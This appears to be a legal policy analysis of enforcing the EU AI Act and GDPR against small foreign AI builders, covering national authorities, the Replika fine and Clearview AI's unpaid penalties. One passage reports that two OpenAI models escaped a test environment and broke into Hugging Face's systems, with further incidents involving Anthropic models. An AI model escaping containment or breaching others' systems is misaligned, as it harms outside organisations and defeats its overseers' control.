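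*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, contrasts the Act with the GDPR, which requires data protection authorities to cooperate through a "one-stop shop" in cross-border cases. That mechanism also depends on the company having an establishment in the Union, so copying it would not have solved the problem of the Belgrade company.

Enforcement will become somewhat easier in December 2027, when the company must appoint a representative for its CV-screening agent. The member state where the representative is based will be the natural one to lead, but the Act does not give it exclusive power, and the company will choose where that is.

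With no lead state, several authorities could pursue the company at once. But if a product has a few customers in each of several countries, each authority is more likely to leave the case to another. If any state acts, it will probably be the one that receives the first serious complaint.

A single national authority could close the whole Union market to the Belgrade company. Article 79 of the Act covers systems that present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, such as a CV screener that marks down older applicants. An authority that finds such a system in breach gives the company at most 15 working days to correct or withdraw it. If the company does not, the authority can ban the system from its national market and notify the Commission and the other states, which then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a prohibited practice. If there is an objection,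 the Commission decides under Article 81 whether the ban was justified. Otherwise, every state must take suitable measures against the system.

### What a national authority can do

Suppose a shopper in Hamburg learns that "Anna", who refused her a refund, is the Belgrade company's AI agent, which the page did not disclose. She complains to the German authority, whose main powers come from Article 14 of Regulation 2019/1020.

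The authority would probably begin by asking for information. It can require technical documents, details of the company's supply chain and any information it needs to identify a website's owner. It can also buy the product under a false identity and test it. This suits an online agent, because an official in Germany can open an account without help from Belgrade. Physical inspections are less useful because the authority can't carry them out outside the Union. The AI Office has the same difficulty with the companies it supervises, because the amended Act lets its officials enter only business premises "located in the Union".

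For a high-risk system, an authority can also demand the source code if the documents are not enough to judge whether it complies. CMS considers this power excessive in most cases and doubts that most authorities could interpret the code. With a wrapper, the code would show the instructions and the tools but not how the model scores an applicant.

The authority must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before making an order. It can then require a correction, in this case one line at the top of the chat window. Most companies would presumably add it. If the Belgrade company refuses, the authority can restrict or prohibit sales in Germany, order the product's withdrawal and impose a fine. For software that runs on the builder's own server, withdrawal would in practice mean that the builder has to close the German accounts itself, although the authority can also tell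 German customers to stop using the agent.

Restricting a product's online presence would work best against an uncooperative foreign company, but this power is the hardest to use. Regulation 2019/1020 allows it only where the product poses a serious risk and no other effective means exist. An authority can then require a website or app to remove content about the product or show visitors a warning. If nobody complies, it can order internet companies to restrict access to the site. A CV screener that systematically rejected disabled applicants might meet these conditions, but a missing notice about a chatbot hardly would.

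Authorities can also ask one another and the AI Office for help, though these requests cannot compel anyone in Serbia. If the Belgrade company rents a server in the Netherlands, the German authority can ask its Dutch counterpart to take measures there or to supply information, which should normally arrive within 30 days. If an investigation of a high-risk wrapper stalls because the model company will not explain its model, the authority can ask the AI Office to obtain the information. This may be the most useful help with wrappers, because the AI Office has direct power over model companies.

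### How many authorities exist, and how many people work on AI

A complaint from Hamburg has no effect unless an authority is ready to receive it. Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, and many missed the deadline. Each state's single point of contact is the authority that deals with Brussels and the other states. Marcelin found that in March 2026 the Commission's list of these contacts had entries for eight of the 27 states. On 17 June the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs a guide to the Act, counted nine states that had designated both of the required kinds of authority, twelve that had designated only some of them, and six that had designated none.

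*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), published on 1 September, gives a more encouraging count. Its database records 41 market surveillance authorities across the EU member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. It classes governance as pending or undefined in only two of the 30 countries, Bulgaria and Iceland. Some of the improvement since June is probably real, but the counts measure different things. Cabas Arráiz includes bodies he found in national laws and decisions, even if the Commission has not yet listed them.

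Denmark shows the risk of relying on any of these lists. The Future of Life Institute classed it as clear in June because a law had designated three authorities the year before. But four days after the transparency duties began, the responsible ministry said it was still working on designating the supervisors, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a Danish news report. The earlier law presumably covered only part of the Act, and a bill to set up the supervision had lapsed when Denmark held an election in March. The chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council objected that a citizen who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain.

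Germany matters most to the Belgrade company. Its cabinet adopted a bill in February 2026 that would give most of the enforcement work to the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy. Parliament had not passed it by mid-June, according to the Future of Life Institute. The European Commission can take a late member state to court, according to its *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*.

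CMS counts around 2,000 market surveillance authorities on the lists that states have sent to the Commission. Nearly all are general product regulators, such as Greece's recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira, which have powers over AI only within their own fields. A lift inspectorate may one day check the AI in a lift, but it will not look for unlabelled chatbots. Article 70 of the Act requires states to give their authorities enough qualified staff, but the trackers count only institutions, not the staff assigned to AI.

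The figures for Brussels are better. Before the August powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the office's evaluation unit at 36 people in late July. The two figures probably include many of the same people. The policy group Pour Demain considered the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The July amendment requires the AI Office to have adequate resources, but it specifies no number and leaves the money to the ordinary budget.

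More staff in Brussels would do little about independent wrappers. Even if the AI Office hired 160 experts on models, the German authority would still have to deal with "Anna".

### Whom the authorities have contacted since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules on models. The requests went to providers of general-purpose models, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who founded a company that acts as the representative of such providers in the Union. He says the AI Office was very cooperative before August and now expects providers to have their documents ready.

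The Commission has not named the companies that received its information requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about security. The Commission wanted to know how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, mainly those that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal requests. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the companies are in the United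 States, Europe and Asia.

The later requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic. In July OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Further incidents followed, some involving Anthropic's models. In October the Commission demanded information from both companies, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation and noted doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), by late November the Commission had sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the Union and what the companies had changed since.

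The August requests show that the AI Office will write to companies on other continents. This is easier with model companies, because those outside the Union must already have a representative in it. All of the requests concerned models. The Commission is still drafting some of its procedural rules for cases about AI systems, including a model company's own agent. The Future of Life Institute commented on the draft on 19 November in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*.

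No national AI Act case against a small company or a company outside the Union had become public by early December 2026. Uuk's newsletter of 24 November mentions none, though it reports that member states compared their experience of market surveillance and prohibited practices at a meeting on 18 November. Some authorities are therefore active, and one of them may have written to a small builder without announcing it. But as far as outsiders can tell, enforcement against companies like the one in Belgrade has not yet gone past the second of the five steps, at which somebody notices the product.

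One reply is that the authorities are right to start with model providers. Before the August deadline, Borak (2026) reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that the AI Office was expected to begin with problems common to all of them, such as safety and security. Thousands of wrappers may use the same model, so correcting a fault in the model corrects it for all of them. The summer's incidents also damaged outside organisations, whereas a missing line in a chat window in Hamburg did not. The heaviest duties for wrapper builders are also still a year away.

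This is a good defence of the AI Office, which has few staff and no power over most wrappers, but it does not excuse the member states. A safer model will not make a builder disclose that "Anna" is software, and only a national authority can require that of an independent builder. National authorities have no models to supervise first, and the deadline for designating them passed a year before the transparency duties began.

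## Replika: data protection law against a small American chatbot company

The AI Act has no enforcement cases yet, but national authorities have enforced the GDPR since 2018. One of the GDPR cases closest to the Belgrade company's situation involves Luka Inc., the San Francisco startup behind Replika, a chatbot that people talk to as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. Italy's data protection authority, known as the Garante, blocked Replika in February 2023 and fined Luka in April 2025.

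Replika dates from 2017, according to Reuters' *Italy's data watchdog fines AI company Replika's developer $5.6 million* (2025). The size of its developer, Luka, is harder to establish because the Garante's decision in the case, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), gives neither turnover nor staff numbers. The Garante withheld the passages on the fine, where turnover would normally appear.

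Luka told the Garante that it designed "proprietary" models and fine-tuned the language model behind the chatbot on users' reactions and short pieces of their conversations, with names removed. The decision names no outside supplier of that model, so it is not clear that Replika was a wrapper. This matters less under the GDPR than under the AI Act, because GDPR duties depend on who decides how to use personal data, regardless of who trained the model.

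### From a block to a fine

The Garante opened the case on its own initiative after press reports and preliminary checks. The app asked new users only for their name, email address and gender, and did not stop those who made clear they were under 18. On 2 February 2023 the Garante's president issued an urgent order restricting Luka's use of data about people in Italy.

Luka complied with the order within a month. On 3 March it wrote that it had blocked access from Italy in the app and on the website. It then asked twice for the order to be lifted, answered a long list of questions and attended a hearing. It offered to remove sexual conversations from the Italian service and to keep romantic ones in a paid version, where the payment card would be a further check on age.

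On 22 June the Garante suspended the block, subject to six conditions. Luka had to show users an updated privacy policy before they registered, put an age check on every registration page, and add a waiting period so that a rejected child could not immediately try again with a different birth date. It also had to give users an easy way to exercise their data rights. The last two conditions required a plan for keeping minors out and a plan for letting users report inappropriate replies. Luka reported on 14 July that it had met all six.

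When the Garante sent formal notice of the alleged breaches in February 2024, Luka neither replied nor asked for a hearing. In its final decision, the Garante assessed the service as it stood on 2 February 2023. It found that Luka had not identified a legal ground for each of its uses of data, including improving its model. Luka's privacy policy was incomplete, partly misleading and available only in English. Luka said the service was for adults and maintained that the app had an age check before the block, but the Garante found no working one. The Garante dropped a further charge about children's consent because Luka did not offer the service to children.

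The Garante also tested the changes Luka had made to the product and found that some were easy to get round. A child could register with a false birth date, change it to the real one afterwards and keep access. A user could avoid the 24-hour waiting period by opening a private browser window and entering another email address. The Garante gave Luka 30 days to correct these faults.

The Garante fined Luka €5 million, according to its press release of 19 May 2025. It opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its model. A builder that only calls another company's API could leave most questions about training to its supplier.

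Luka has probably appealed, because both documents carry a note that one extra penalty, publication of the order, does not apply while an appeal is pending. In a case about OpenAI, the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, treated such penalties as automatically suspended once a company appeals. No judgment on Luka's fine or payment of it seems to have become public by early December 2026.

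An appeal can make a foreign company's fine easier to collect. The Rome court suspended OpenAI's €15 million fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee from a bank or insurer for the full amount. If a court set the same condition for Luka, Italy could collect from the guarantor without pursuing Luka in California. Companies may also have a reason to settle. Meta can halve an Italian fine of €805 million by complying (Rijo, 2026, *Meta can halve Italy's €805m Facebook fine by complying, decision shows*). The same discount would have reduced Luka's fine to €2.5 million.

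The case therefore completed the first four of the five steps. At the fifth, the block had an effect, but the result of the fine is unknown.

### Whether Luka offered its service to people in Italy

Under Article 3(2), the GDPR can cover a company with no establishment in the Union if it offers goods or services to people there, even free of charge, or monitors their behaviour. Inside Privacy's *EDPB Adopts Final Version of Guidelines on Territorial Scope of the GDPR* explains that the test applies to each use of data. The law could therefore cover Luka's dealings with users in Milan but not with users in Texas.

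The first ground applies only if the company intends to serve people in the Union. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR* (2019) list signs of that intention, mostly from case law on consumer contracts. Privacy World's *Article 3(2) of the GDPR and the second criterion* mentions naming a member state, the choice of language and currency, the ending of the web address, delivery to the Union, advertising and payments to search engines. Authorities weigh the signs together, case by case.

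The Garante cited these guidelines but hardly used them. Its evidence that Luka offered Replika in Italy was Luka's letter of 3 March, in which the company said it had blocked access from Italy. This is weak evidence, because a company can block a country it never tried to attract. The privacy policy was only in English, which is slight evidence that Luka was not targeting Italy, but the Garante counted this as a breach without discussing what it implied about targeting. However, Luka had admitted to having some users in Italy and did not contest the point after the formal notice. The Garante's conclusion may well be right, but a company that wanted to contest it would have had grounds to do so.

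The letter also illustrates a risk for other builders, since a company that complies quickly and says so may supply the evidence that the law applied to it.

The Garante did not rely on monitoring, although Replika helped users track their moods. To decide whether collecting data online counts as monitoring, the EDPB looks at why the company collects the data and whether it then analyses or profiles the person. A companion chatbot that records someone's mood over several months seems to fit these criteria quite well.

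### An agent that reads the inbox

Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, now has a company, Wabi, whose product is much closer to an agent. It opened to the public in October 2026, helps groups make plans, and can connect to their members' email, calendars and bank accounts. It may pass requests and data from these accounts to Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *Replika Founder Opens Wabi's AI Assistant for Group Chats* (2026). The service is currently free, but that would not exempt it from the GDPR.

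Suppose the Belgrade company builds something similar, an agent that reads a subscriber's inbox, sorts the messages and drafts replies. Whether the GDPR applies depends largely on how the company sells the agent.

| Sign | Points towards serving Germany | Points away |
|---|---|---|
| Language | German website and menus | English only |
| Currency | Prices in euros | Prices in dollars |
| Web address | Ends in .de | Ends in .com |
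| Advertising | Paid search results shown in Germany | None in the Union |
| Named countries | "Sorts letters from your German tax office" | No country named |

Delivery means little for software. Pricing in euros is a weaker sign in Serbia than in America, because Serbian sellers often quote prices in euros to one another. A company with every feature in the right-hand column could still have German subscribers. A few who found the site on their own would probably not bring it under the GDPR, but if it keeps sending invoices to German addresses, it will find it harder to say that it never meant to serve Germans. If a company sells only to Americans, a subscriber who checks his mail on holiday in Rome makes no difference.

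Monitoring could bring the agent under the GDPR even if its marketing does not. An agent that fetches one message on request hardly monitors anyone. But an agent that records whom the subscriber answers first, how quickly and in what tone, so that it can predict the next reply, is analysing behaviour, and if the subscriber is in Munich, that behaviour takes place in the Union.

An inbox also contains messages from people who never signed up for the service. If a dentist in Vienna writes to a subscriber in Belgrade, the agent reads her message, but the company offers her no service, so the first ground does not seem to cover her data. The second might, if the agent keeps a profile of each correspondent. A builder whose agent reads only what the task requires and keeps no profiles therefore has a better legal position and less data to lose.

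### The representative and the Locatefamily.com fine

A company that falls under Article 3(2) of the GDPR must normally appoint a representative in the Union, in writing, under Article 27. Authorities and individuals can contact the representative instead of the company, as the law firm Bird & Bird explains in a note on a Dutch fine. The GDPR would already require a representative for the inbox agent. Under the AI Act, a company that builds its product on another firm's model will need one only for a high-risk system, and only from December 2027.

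A private company is exempt from appointing a representative only if its use of data is occasional, does not include sensitive data or criminal records on a large scale, and is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. The number of its employees is irrelevant. An inbox agent does not qualify because it uses data every day. It would probably fail the other conditions too, since people's mail includes medical appointments and trade union newsletters. The exemption might help a Serbian consultant who once analyses a small customer survey for a client.

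Luka had no representative and told the Garante that it did not need one because it had an establishment in the Netherlands. The Garante rejected the claim to a Dutch establishment, so it seems Luka should have appointed a representative. Yet the Garante did not find a breach of Article 27 in its final decision.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority took the duty to appoint a representative in the Union more seriously when it fined Locatefamily.com, a site that publishes people's addresses and telephone numbers, often without their knowledge. People who wanted their details removed had no one in the Union to contact, according to the authority's *Fine of 525,000 euros for Locatefamily.com* (2021). EFDPO's *The first administrative fine for failure to appoint DB representative* reports that no authority had previously fined a company for this failure when it had no head office or branch in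 the Union.

The authority also ordered the site to appoint a representative or pay €20,000 for every two weeks of delay, up to €120,000, so with the €525,000 fine it could owe as much as €645,000. Herefordshire & Worcestershire Chamber of Commerce's *Dutch DPA imposes fine of €525,000 on Locatefamily.com* (2021) found no sign of an appointment, though only a day after the announcement. It describes the company as American, while Doyle Clayton's *Failure to appoint an EU representative results in €525,000 fine* calls its location unclear. There was therefore some doubt about where to send the fine, as well as the question of whether an American court would enforce it.

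A representative is useful to an authority because it provides an address. But a company that intends to ignore the GDPR will not appoint one, and a fine for failing to do so is as hard to enforce as any other fine against it.

### One lead authority or thirty countries

Luka's claim about the Netherlands would have changed which authority handled the case. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop" rule in Article 56, when a company has a main or single establishment in the Union, that country's authority leads on cross-border matters. Without an establishment, Article 55 applies, and every national authority may act on its own territory. Counting Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, a foreign builder could face authorities in 30 countries. Appointing a representative does not reduce that number, because a representative does not count as an establishment.

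Luka said some of its employees worked in the Netherlands, including people who made decisions about the language model. It did not name a Dutch company or provide any registration document, and its terms of service described it as a Delaware company operating in San Francisco. The Garante therefore found no evidence of an establishment and kept the case.

OpenAI managed what Luka had attempted. It had no establishment in the Union when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Garante opened formal proceedings against it in January 2024. Three weeks later, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its single establishment. The Garante fined OpenAI in November 2024, but the Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026. It held that the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland, because a case must move if the company's establishment changes at any time before the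 final decision. The court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law.

PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* cites two legal scholars, Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, who think other foreign companies could copy this. A company could launch in the EU without an establishment there, wait to see who investigates, and then open an office in the country whose authority it prefers. They also doubt that the Irish authority can punish what happened before the office existed, which may mean that no authority can. The ruling is a single judgment from a first-instance court, and a higher court may disagree.

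The move is less attractive to a company with two founders. The office must be real, with people who do some of the work, and it would give an authority premises to inspect and perhaps a bank account to pursue. The Belgrade company would deal with one authority instead of many, but that authority could enforce its decisions against the company, which the others can hardly do now.

In practice, a company subject to the law in thirty countries may face a case in only one. As far as the decision shows, the Garante acted alone against Luka. Its order covered only people in Italy, so Luka could obey it by closing the service there and still operate in the rest of the Union.

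### Builders that decide and builders that follow instructions

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor uses the data on a controller's behalf. Luka was a controller because it decided what data to collect from its users and what to do with it.

For the Belgrade company's customer-service agent, by contrast, the shop in Lyon is the controller, because it decides to answer complaints with the agent and provides the customer records. The Belgrade company is the shop's processor, and the American model company and the server host are usually further processors. The shop must have a legal ground for using the shopper's data and must tell her about that use. The builder mainly has to follow the shop's instructions and keep the data safe.

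Each company's role depends on what it does, whatever the contract calls it. Luka distinguished between holding conversations with users and developing its model, and the Garante expected a legal ground for each. If the Belgrade company kept the shoppers' complaints to improve its agent for other customers, it would become a controller for that second use. It would need its own legal ground and would have to inform people in Lyon who have never heard of it. A small builder could easily overlook this, because old conversations are the most convenient material for improving an agent.

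The builder of the inbox agent is a controller if individuals subscribe to it and the builder decides what to store and analyse, but a processor if an accountancy firm buys it for its staff and sets the rules.

### The customer's contract and the transfer rules

A business customer can bind the Belgrade builder to GDPR duties without any action by an authority. Under Article 28, the Lyon shop may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and it must have a written contract with them. The contract must require the builder to follow the shop's documented instructions, keep the data secure, help the shop answer shoppers' requests, accept audits, and delete or return the data at the end. It must also bar the builder from bringing in another processor without the shop's permission. Without such a contract, the shop itself is in breach, and the French authority can easily act against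 it.

A second set of rules applies because the data leave the Union. The shop may send personal data freely to a country outside the Union if the European Commission has decided that the country protects such data adequately. The Commission has made no such decision for Serbia, so the shop will normally use standard contractual clauses, which the Commission wrote and the parties may not weaken.

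By signing these clauses, the Belgrade company accepts some obligations that an authority cannot impose on it. It accepts the jurisdiction of the competent data protection authority and promises to answer its questions and comply with its measures. It also accepts the jurisdiction of a member state's courts, and the shopper can enforce many of the clauses herself. French officials still cannot inspect the office in Belgrade, but if the company breaks its promises, the shop has to stop sending it data, including the messages its customer-service agent needs to work.

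The Belgrade company passes the shopper's message to the American model company, so it needs the shop's permission and comparable promises from the model company. Here too, the builder has to rely on the model company's standard terms. Wabi, for instance, says its agreements forbid its model suppliers from training on users' data.

The Commission wrote the current clauses for recipients whose own use of the data is outside the GDPR, but the GDPR may apply directly to the Belgrade company under Article 3(2). Businesses tend to sign the clauses anyway.

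How well the contract works depends on the customer. A hospital or a bank will read the builder's answers and may send an auditor, while a small shop may click "accept" and never look at the contract again. Even so, many builders will first encounter the GDPR through a customer's questionnaire.

None of this applied to Replika, because its users were private individuals with no purchasing department. The transfer rules did not apply either, because a person in Italy who types directly into an American company's app does not count as an exporter. Luka made this argument, and the Garante accepted it and criticised the privacy policy for suggesting otherwise. For a consumer product like this, any pressure has to come from an authority, a court or an intermediary such as an app store.

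### Higher ceilings, and amendments that leave them alone

The GDPR sets two maximum fines. For breaches such as failing to appoint a representative or having no contract with a processor, the maximum is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover. For breaches of the basic principles, people's rights or the transfer rules, it is €20 million or 4%. In both cases the maximum is whichever figure is higher, even for the smallest companies.

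The AI Act's lower-of rule limits the Belgrade company's fine for most breaches to €18,000. The GDPR's ceiling is the higher of €20 million and 4% of turnover. For the Belgrade company, 4% would be €24,000, so the ceiling is €20 million, or 33 years' turnover. For Meta, the percentage sets the cap, which Rijo reports as €6.84 billion in the Italian case. Luka's ceiling was €20 million unless its turnover exceeded €500 million, which is very unlikely for a startup of this kind, so its fine was probably a quarter of the maximum.

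Every fine must be proportionate, so no authority would fine two founders €20 million. The Garante fined an online retailer €5,000 for sending promotional texts after a customer had asked it to delete his data (Rijo, 2026, *Italy's Garante fines Barbuti €5,000 for texts sent after erasure request*). A small builder is more likely to face a fine of that order than one in the millions. Still, the AI Act gives small builders a firm limit, whereas under the GDPR they depend on the authority's judgment.

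The Union's digital simplification package will probably not change this. Its amendments to the AI Act became law in July 2026, but those to the GDPR are still pending. According to PPC Land, the pending changes include new grounds of legitimate interest for training AI and a new definition of personal data. The Commission's proposal does not amend the GDPR's articles on territorial scope, representatives, processors, transfers or maximum fines.

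The proposed definition could still help some builders, because information would not be personal data for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. If the Lyon shop removed names and order numbers before sending a complaint to Belgrade, the builder might be able to argue that it held no personal data. The definition would not help the builder of an inbox agent, which routinely handles names and addresses.

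The amendments would not have helped Luka either. Its breach was that by February 2023 it had not identified a legal ground for using data to develop its model, or told users about one. Even if the amendments had made a ground easier to establish, Luka would still have had to state it in its privacy policy. In a letter of May 2023 and an undated assessment, Luka claimed a legitimate interest in developing the model, but the assessment lacked the reasoning that the law requires.

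### Why Luka answered, and whether a smaller company would

Luka attended the hearing and sent the Garante six letters between March and July 2023, when it was trying to reopen its service in Italy. It did not answer the notice of February 2024, when it faced only findings about the past, a possible fine and further instructions. The timing suggests that access to the market mattered more to the company than the prospect of a fine, though Luka has not explained its silence and there may be an ordinary reason for it, such as a change of lawyers.

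Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) finds much the same with larger companies. Within weeks of the Garante blocking ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI added a privacy notice, an age check and a way for people to opt out of having their data used for training. A court overturned the later fine. However, a block does not always get a company to cooperate. The article describes DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, as effectively excluded from Italy because it failed to engage.

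Luka also had more to protect than most small builders. Replika was well known, and *Wenn der neue Freund einem Konzern gehört* (2026), an article from the German digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, still counts it among the best-known companion apps. Luka depended on Apple's App Store to distribute the app, and a public dispute about children and sexual content could have spread to other countries. Luka could also pay for outside advisers.

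The Belgrade company would probably answer a German authority, because its paying customers are in Germany and would ask why if it didn't. With three subscribers in Italy, it would more likely spend an afternoon blocking Italian visitors and ignore the Garante's letter. The block would meet the most urgent part of an order like the one Luka received by stopping the collection of new data in Italy, but the company would still have to deal with the data it already held. A builder selling to consumers under an untraceable brand name would have even less reason to reply, and the Garante might never have heard of it. The Garante learned about Replika from the press, which mostly covers widely used products.

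## Clearview AI: fines that go unpaid abroad

While Luka answered the Garante's letters as it tried to get back into Italy, Clearview AI, a facial recognition company in New York, has mostly ignored the Union's authorities. It says it has no customers there. Clearview is not a small company and does not build agents. But the authorities know who runs it and where it is, and five of them have found that it breaks the GDPR, yet their orders have had little effect. Enforcement is therefore difficult here for reasons other than an unknown operator or a doubtful breach.

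Clearview's software copies photographs of faces from public web pages and turns each face into a series of numbers. A customer, usually a police force, uploads a picture of someone, and the software returns the most similar faces with links to where they appeared. *Netherlands* (2024), the Library of Congress's summary of the Dutch decision, puts the database at more than 30 billion photos. By October 2025 the company was claiming more than 60 billion, according to noyb, an Austrian privacy group. The authorities apply the GDPR because Clearview monitors people in the Union, even though it sells them nothing.

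### The fines and what became of them

Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, according to Tech Monitor. France added €5.2 million the following April because the company had not obeyed an order to stop, as Compliance Week reported. The EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023) describes orders to erase the complainant's data and appoint a representative in the Union, but mentions no fine. The Dutch authority imposed the largest fine and issued four orders to end the breaches, according to the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*.

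| Country | Date | Decision | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million | No sign of payment |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million | Not paid |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million and an order to stop | Not paid, order ignored |
| France | April 2023 | €5.2 million | No sign of payment |
| Austria | 10 May 2023 | Erase one person's data, appoint a representative | No representative a year later |
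| Netherlands | 16 May 2024 | €30.5 million and four orders | Not paid by mid-2025 |

Clearview's fines add up to €95.7 million. It could owe up to €5.1 million more for disobeying the Dutch orders, which would bring the total just above the €100 million that people usually quote.

Clearview seems to have paid none of these fines. Computable's *AP toont tanden in acties tegen Uber en Clearview* (2024), a Dutch trade report, says that the French and Greek authorities failed to collect any money. An August 2025 update to Werner's *Dutch DPA Fines Clearview AI €30.5 Million for Illegal Data Collection* (2024) says that the Dutch fine was unpaid and the extra penalty was growing. CyberInsider reports that the company also kept using Europeans' data. Some of this evidence comes from noyb, which campaigns against Clearview, and no authority seems to have published what it has received. But Clearview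 hardly disputes that the fines are unpaid. Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO* reports that its chief legal officer called the Dutch decision "unlawful, devoid of due process" and unenforceable.

In 2022 Clearview's chief executive said that the company could not tell which people in its database lived in France. The claim has some merit, because a photograph does not show where a person lives, but it does not explain why Clearview left unanswered two requests from people in the Netherlands who wanted to see their own data. The Dutch authority concluded that the company had knowingly continued its practices after other authorities had punished it.

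Clearview did not object to the Dutch decision and so lost its right to appeal, according to ABC News' *Clearview AI fined $33.7 million by Dutch data protection watchdog*. noyb says Clearview did not challenge the other EU decisions either. Ignoring the decisions saved the company legal fees but made the fines final. If Clearview opened a bank account in Amsterdam, the Dutch authority could try to collect its fine from that account without arguing the case again.

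In its annual report for 2024, the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, counts its action against Clearview among its successful interventions. That overstates the result, unless the aim was to keep Dutch organisations from using the product. The authority warned them that using it would be illegal and could lead to a fine.

### Why foreign courts do not collect the money

To collect the fine in New York, the Dutch authority would need an American court to enforce it, and the court would probably refuse for the same reason Kastlová gave in the Locatefamily.com case. The US Supreme Court stated the rule against enforcing foreign penalties in *The Antelope* (1825): "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), it explained that a law is penal in this sense if it punishes a wrong against the public rather than compensates an injured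 person. A GDPR fine fits this definition because it goes to the state and is meant to punish and deter.

The usual justification is that punishment is part of governing, so a court that collected another government's fines would be helping to carry out that government's policies. If it helped only with policies it liked, it would be judging foreign states, which judges prefer to leave to diplomats. Some also worry that the person fined may never have had a fair hearing. That worry has little force for Clearview, which chose not to go to court in the Netherlands, but the rule does not depend on it.

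EU members have agreed to collect one another's fines for many offences, but the Dutch authority has no such arrangement with the United States, so it can collect only from assets in the Union. Clearview has no office or staff there, and no customers who owe it money that the authority could seize. Appointing a representative would have made little difference, because under the EDPB's guidelines on territorial scope a representative is not liable for the company's own breaches.

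The Belgrade company is more exposed because it has German customers. If the Hamburg firm owes it €2,000 for last month's use of the agent, that debt is an asset in Germany, and a German authority could in principle order the firm to pay the state instead. A builder that takes card payments may also have a balance with a payment company in Ireland. These sums are small, but a small builder's fine would probably be small too.

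### The British case

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the Union, and it is the only European country where Clearview has contested a fine. In May 2022 the British regulator fined the company £7.5 million and ordered it to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it held. Clearview appealed, arguing among other things that the regulator had no jurisdiction, and in October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal accepted that argument. According to 11KBW (2025), the barristers' chambers that supplied lawyers to both sides, the tribunal found that the law applied to Clearview geographically but did not cover this kind of activity.

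In *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc*, the Upper Tribunal reversed that result on 6 October 2025. Clearview had argued that a British regulator should not interfere in police and security work for foreign states. The judges held that the GDPR's exclusion covers only activities over which the member states have kept control, so serving such clients does not exempt a private company from the law.

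The judges also gave "monitoring" a broad meaning. It includes software collecting and sorting personal data so that somebody can later build a profile, even if no human watches. A company can even come under the law because its use of data relates to monitoring by its customers. Suppose the Belgrade company sold American recruiters an agent that searches the web for engineers in Munich and keeps a file on each. On this reading, the GDPR would cover the company even if it had no customers in the Union. The ruling does not bind courts in the Union, although the judges interpreted the EU's text as well as the British one.

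The case was due to return to the First-tier Tribunal for a decision on the breaches themselves, but in December 2025 Clearview got permission to appeal on jurisdiction again, according to the regulator's statement *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (ICO, 2025). The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, lists three questions: whether Clearview itself monitors people, whether its work relates to its clients' monitoring, and whether serving foreign states takes it outside the law's scope. His account relies on the written argument of a campaign group that supports the regulator.

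No judgment seems to have appeared by early December 2026. If Clearview loses, a tribunal must still decide whether it broke the law and how much it should pay, and under British law the regulator cannot collect until the appeals end. It would then face the same difficulty in New York as the Dutch regulator. In 2025, 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* said the delay, then almost three and a half years and now four and a half, showed how hard it is to regulate global technology companies.

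Clearview may fear the order to delete data more than the fine. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that the company argued deletion could end its business. That might explain why it appealed, though not why it ignored similar orders from the Union.

### Going after the directors

When the Dutch authority announced its fine in September 2024, its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said it would investigate whether it could fine Clearview's managers personally. In his view, directors are liable if they know about a breach and can stop it but let it continue. According to Computable, the authority was considering this step in case it could not collect the fines. Two years later, no result of the investigation seems to be public.

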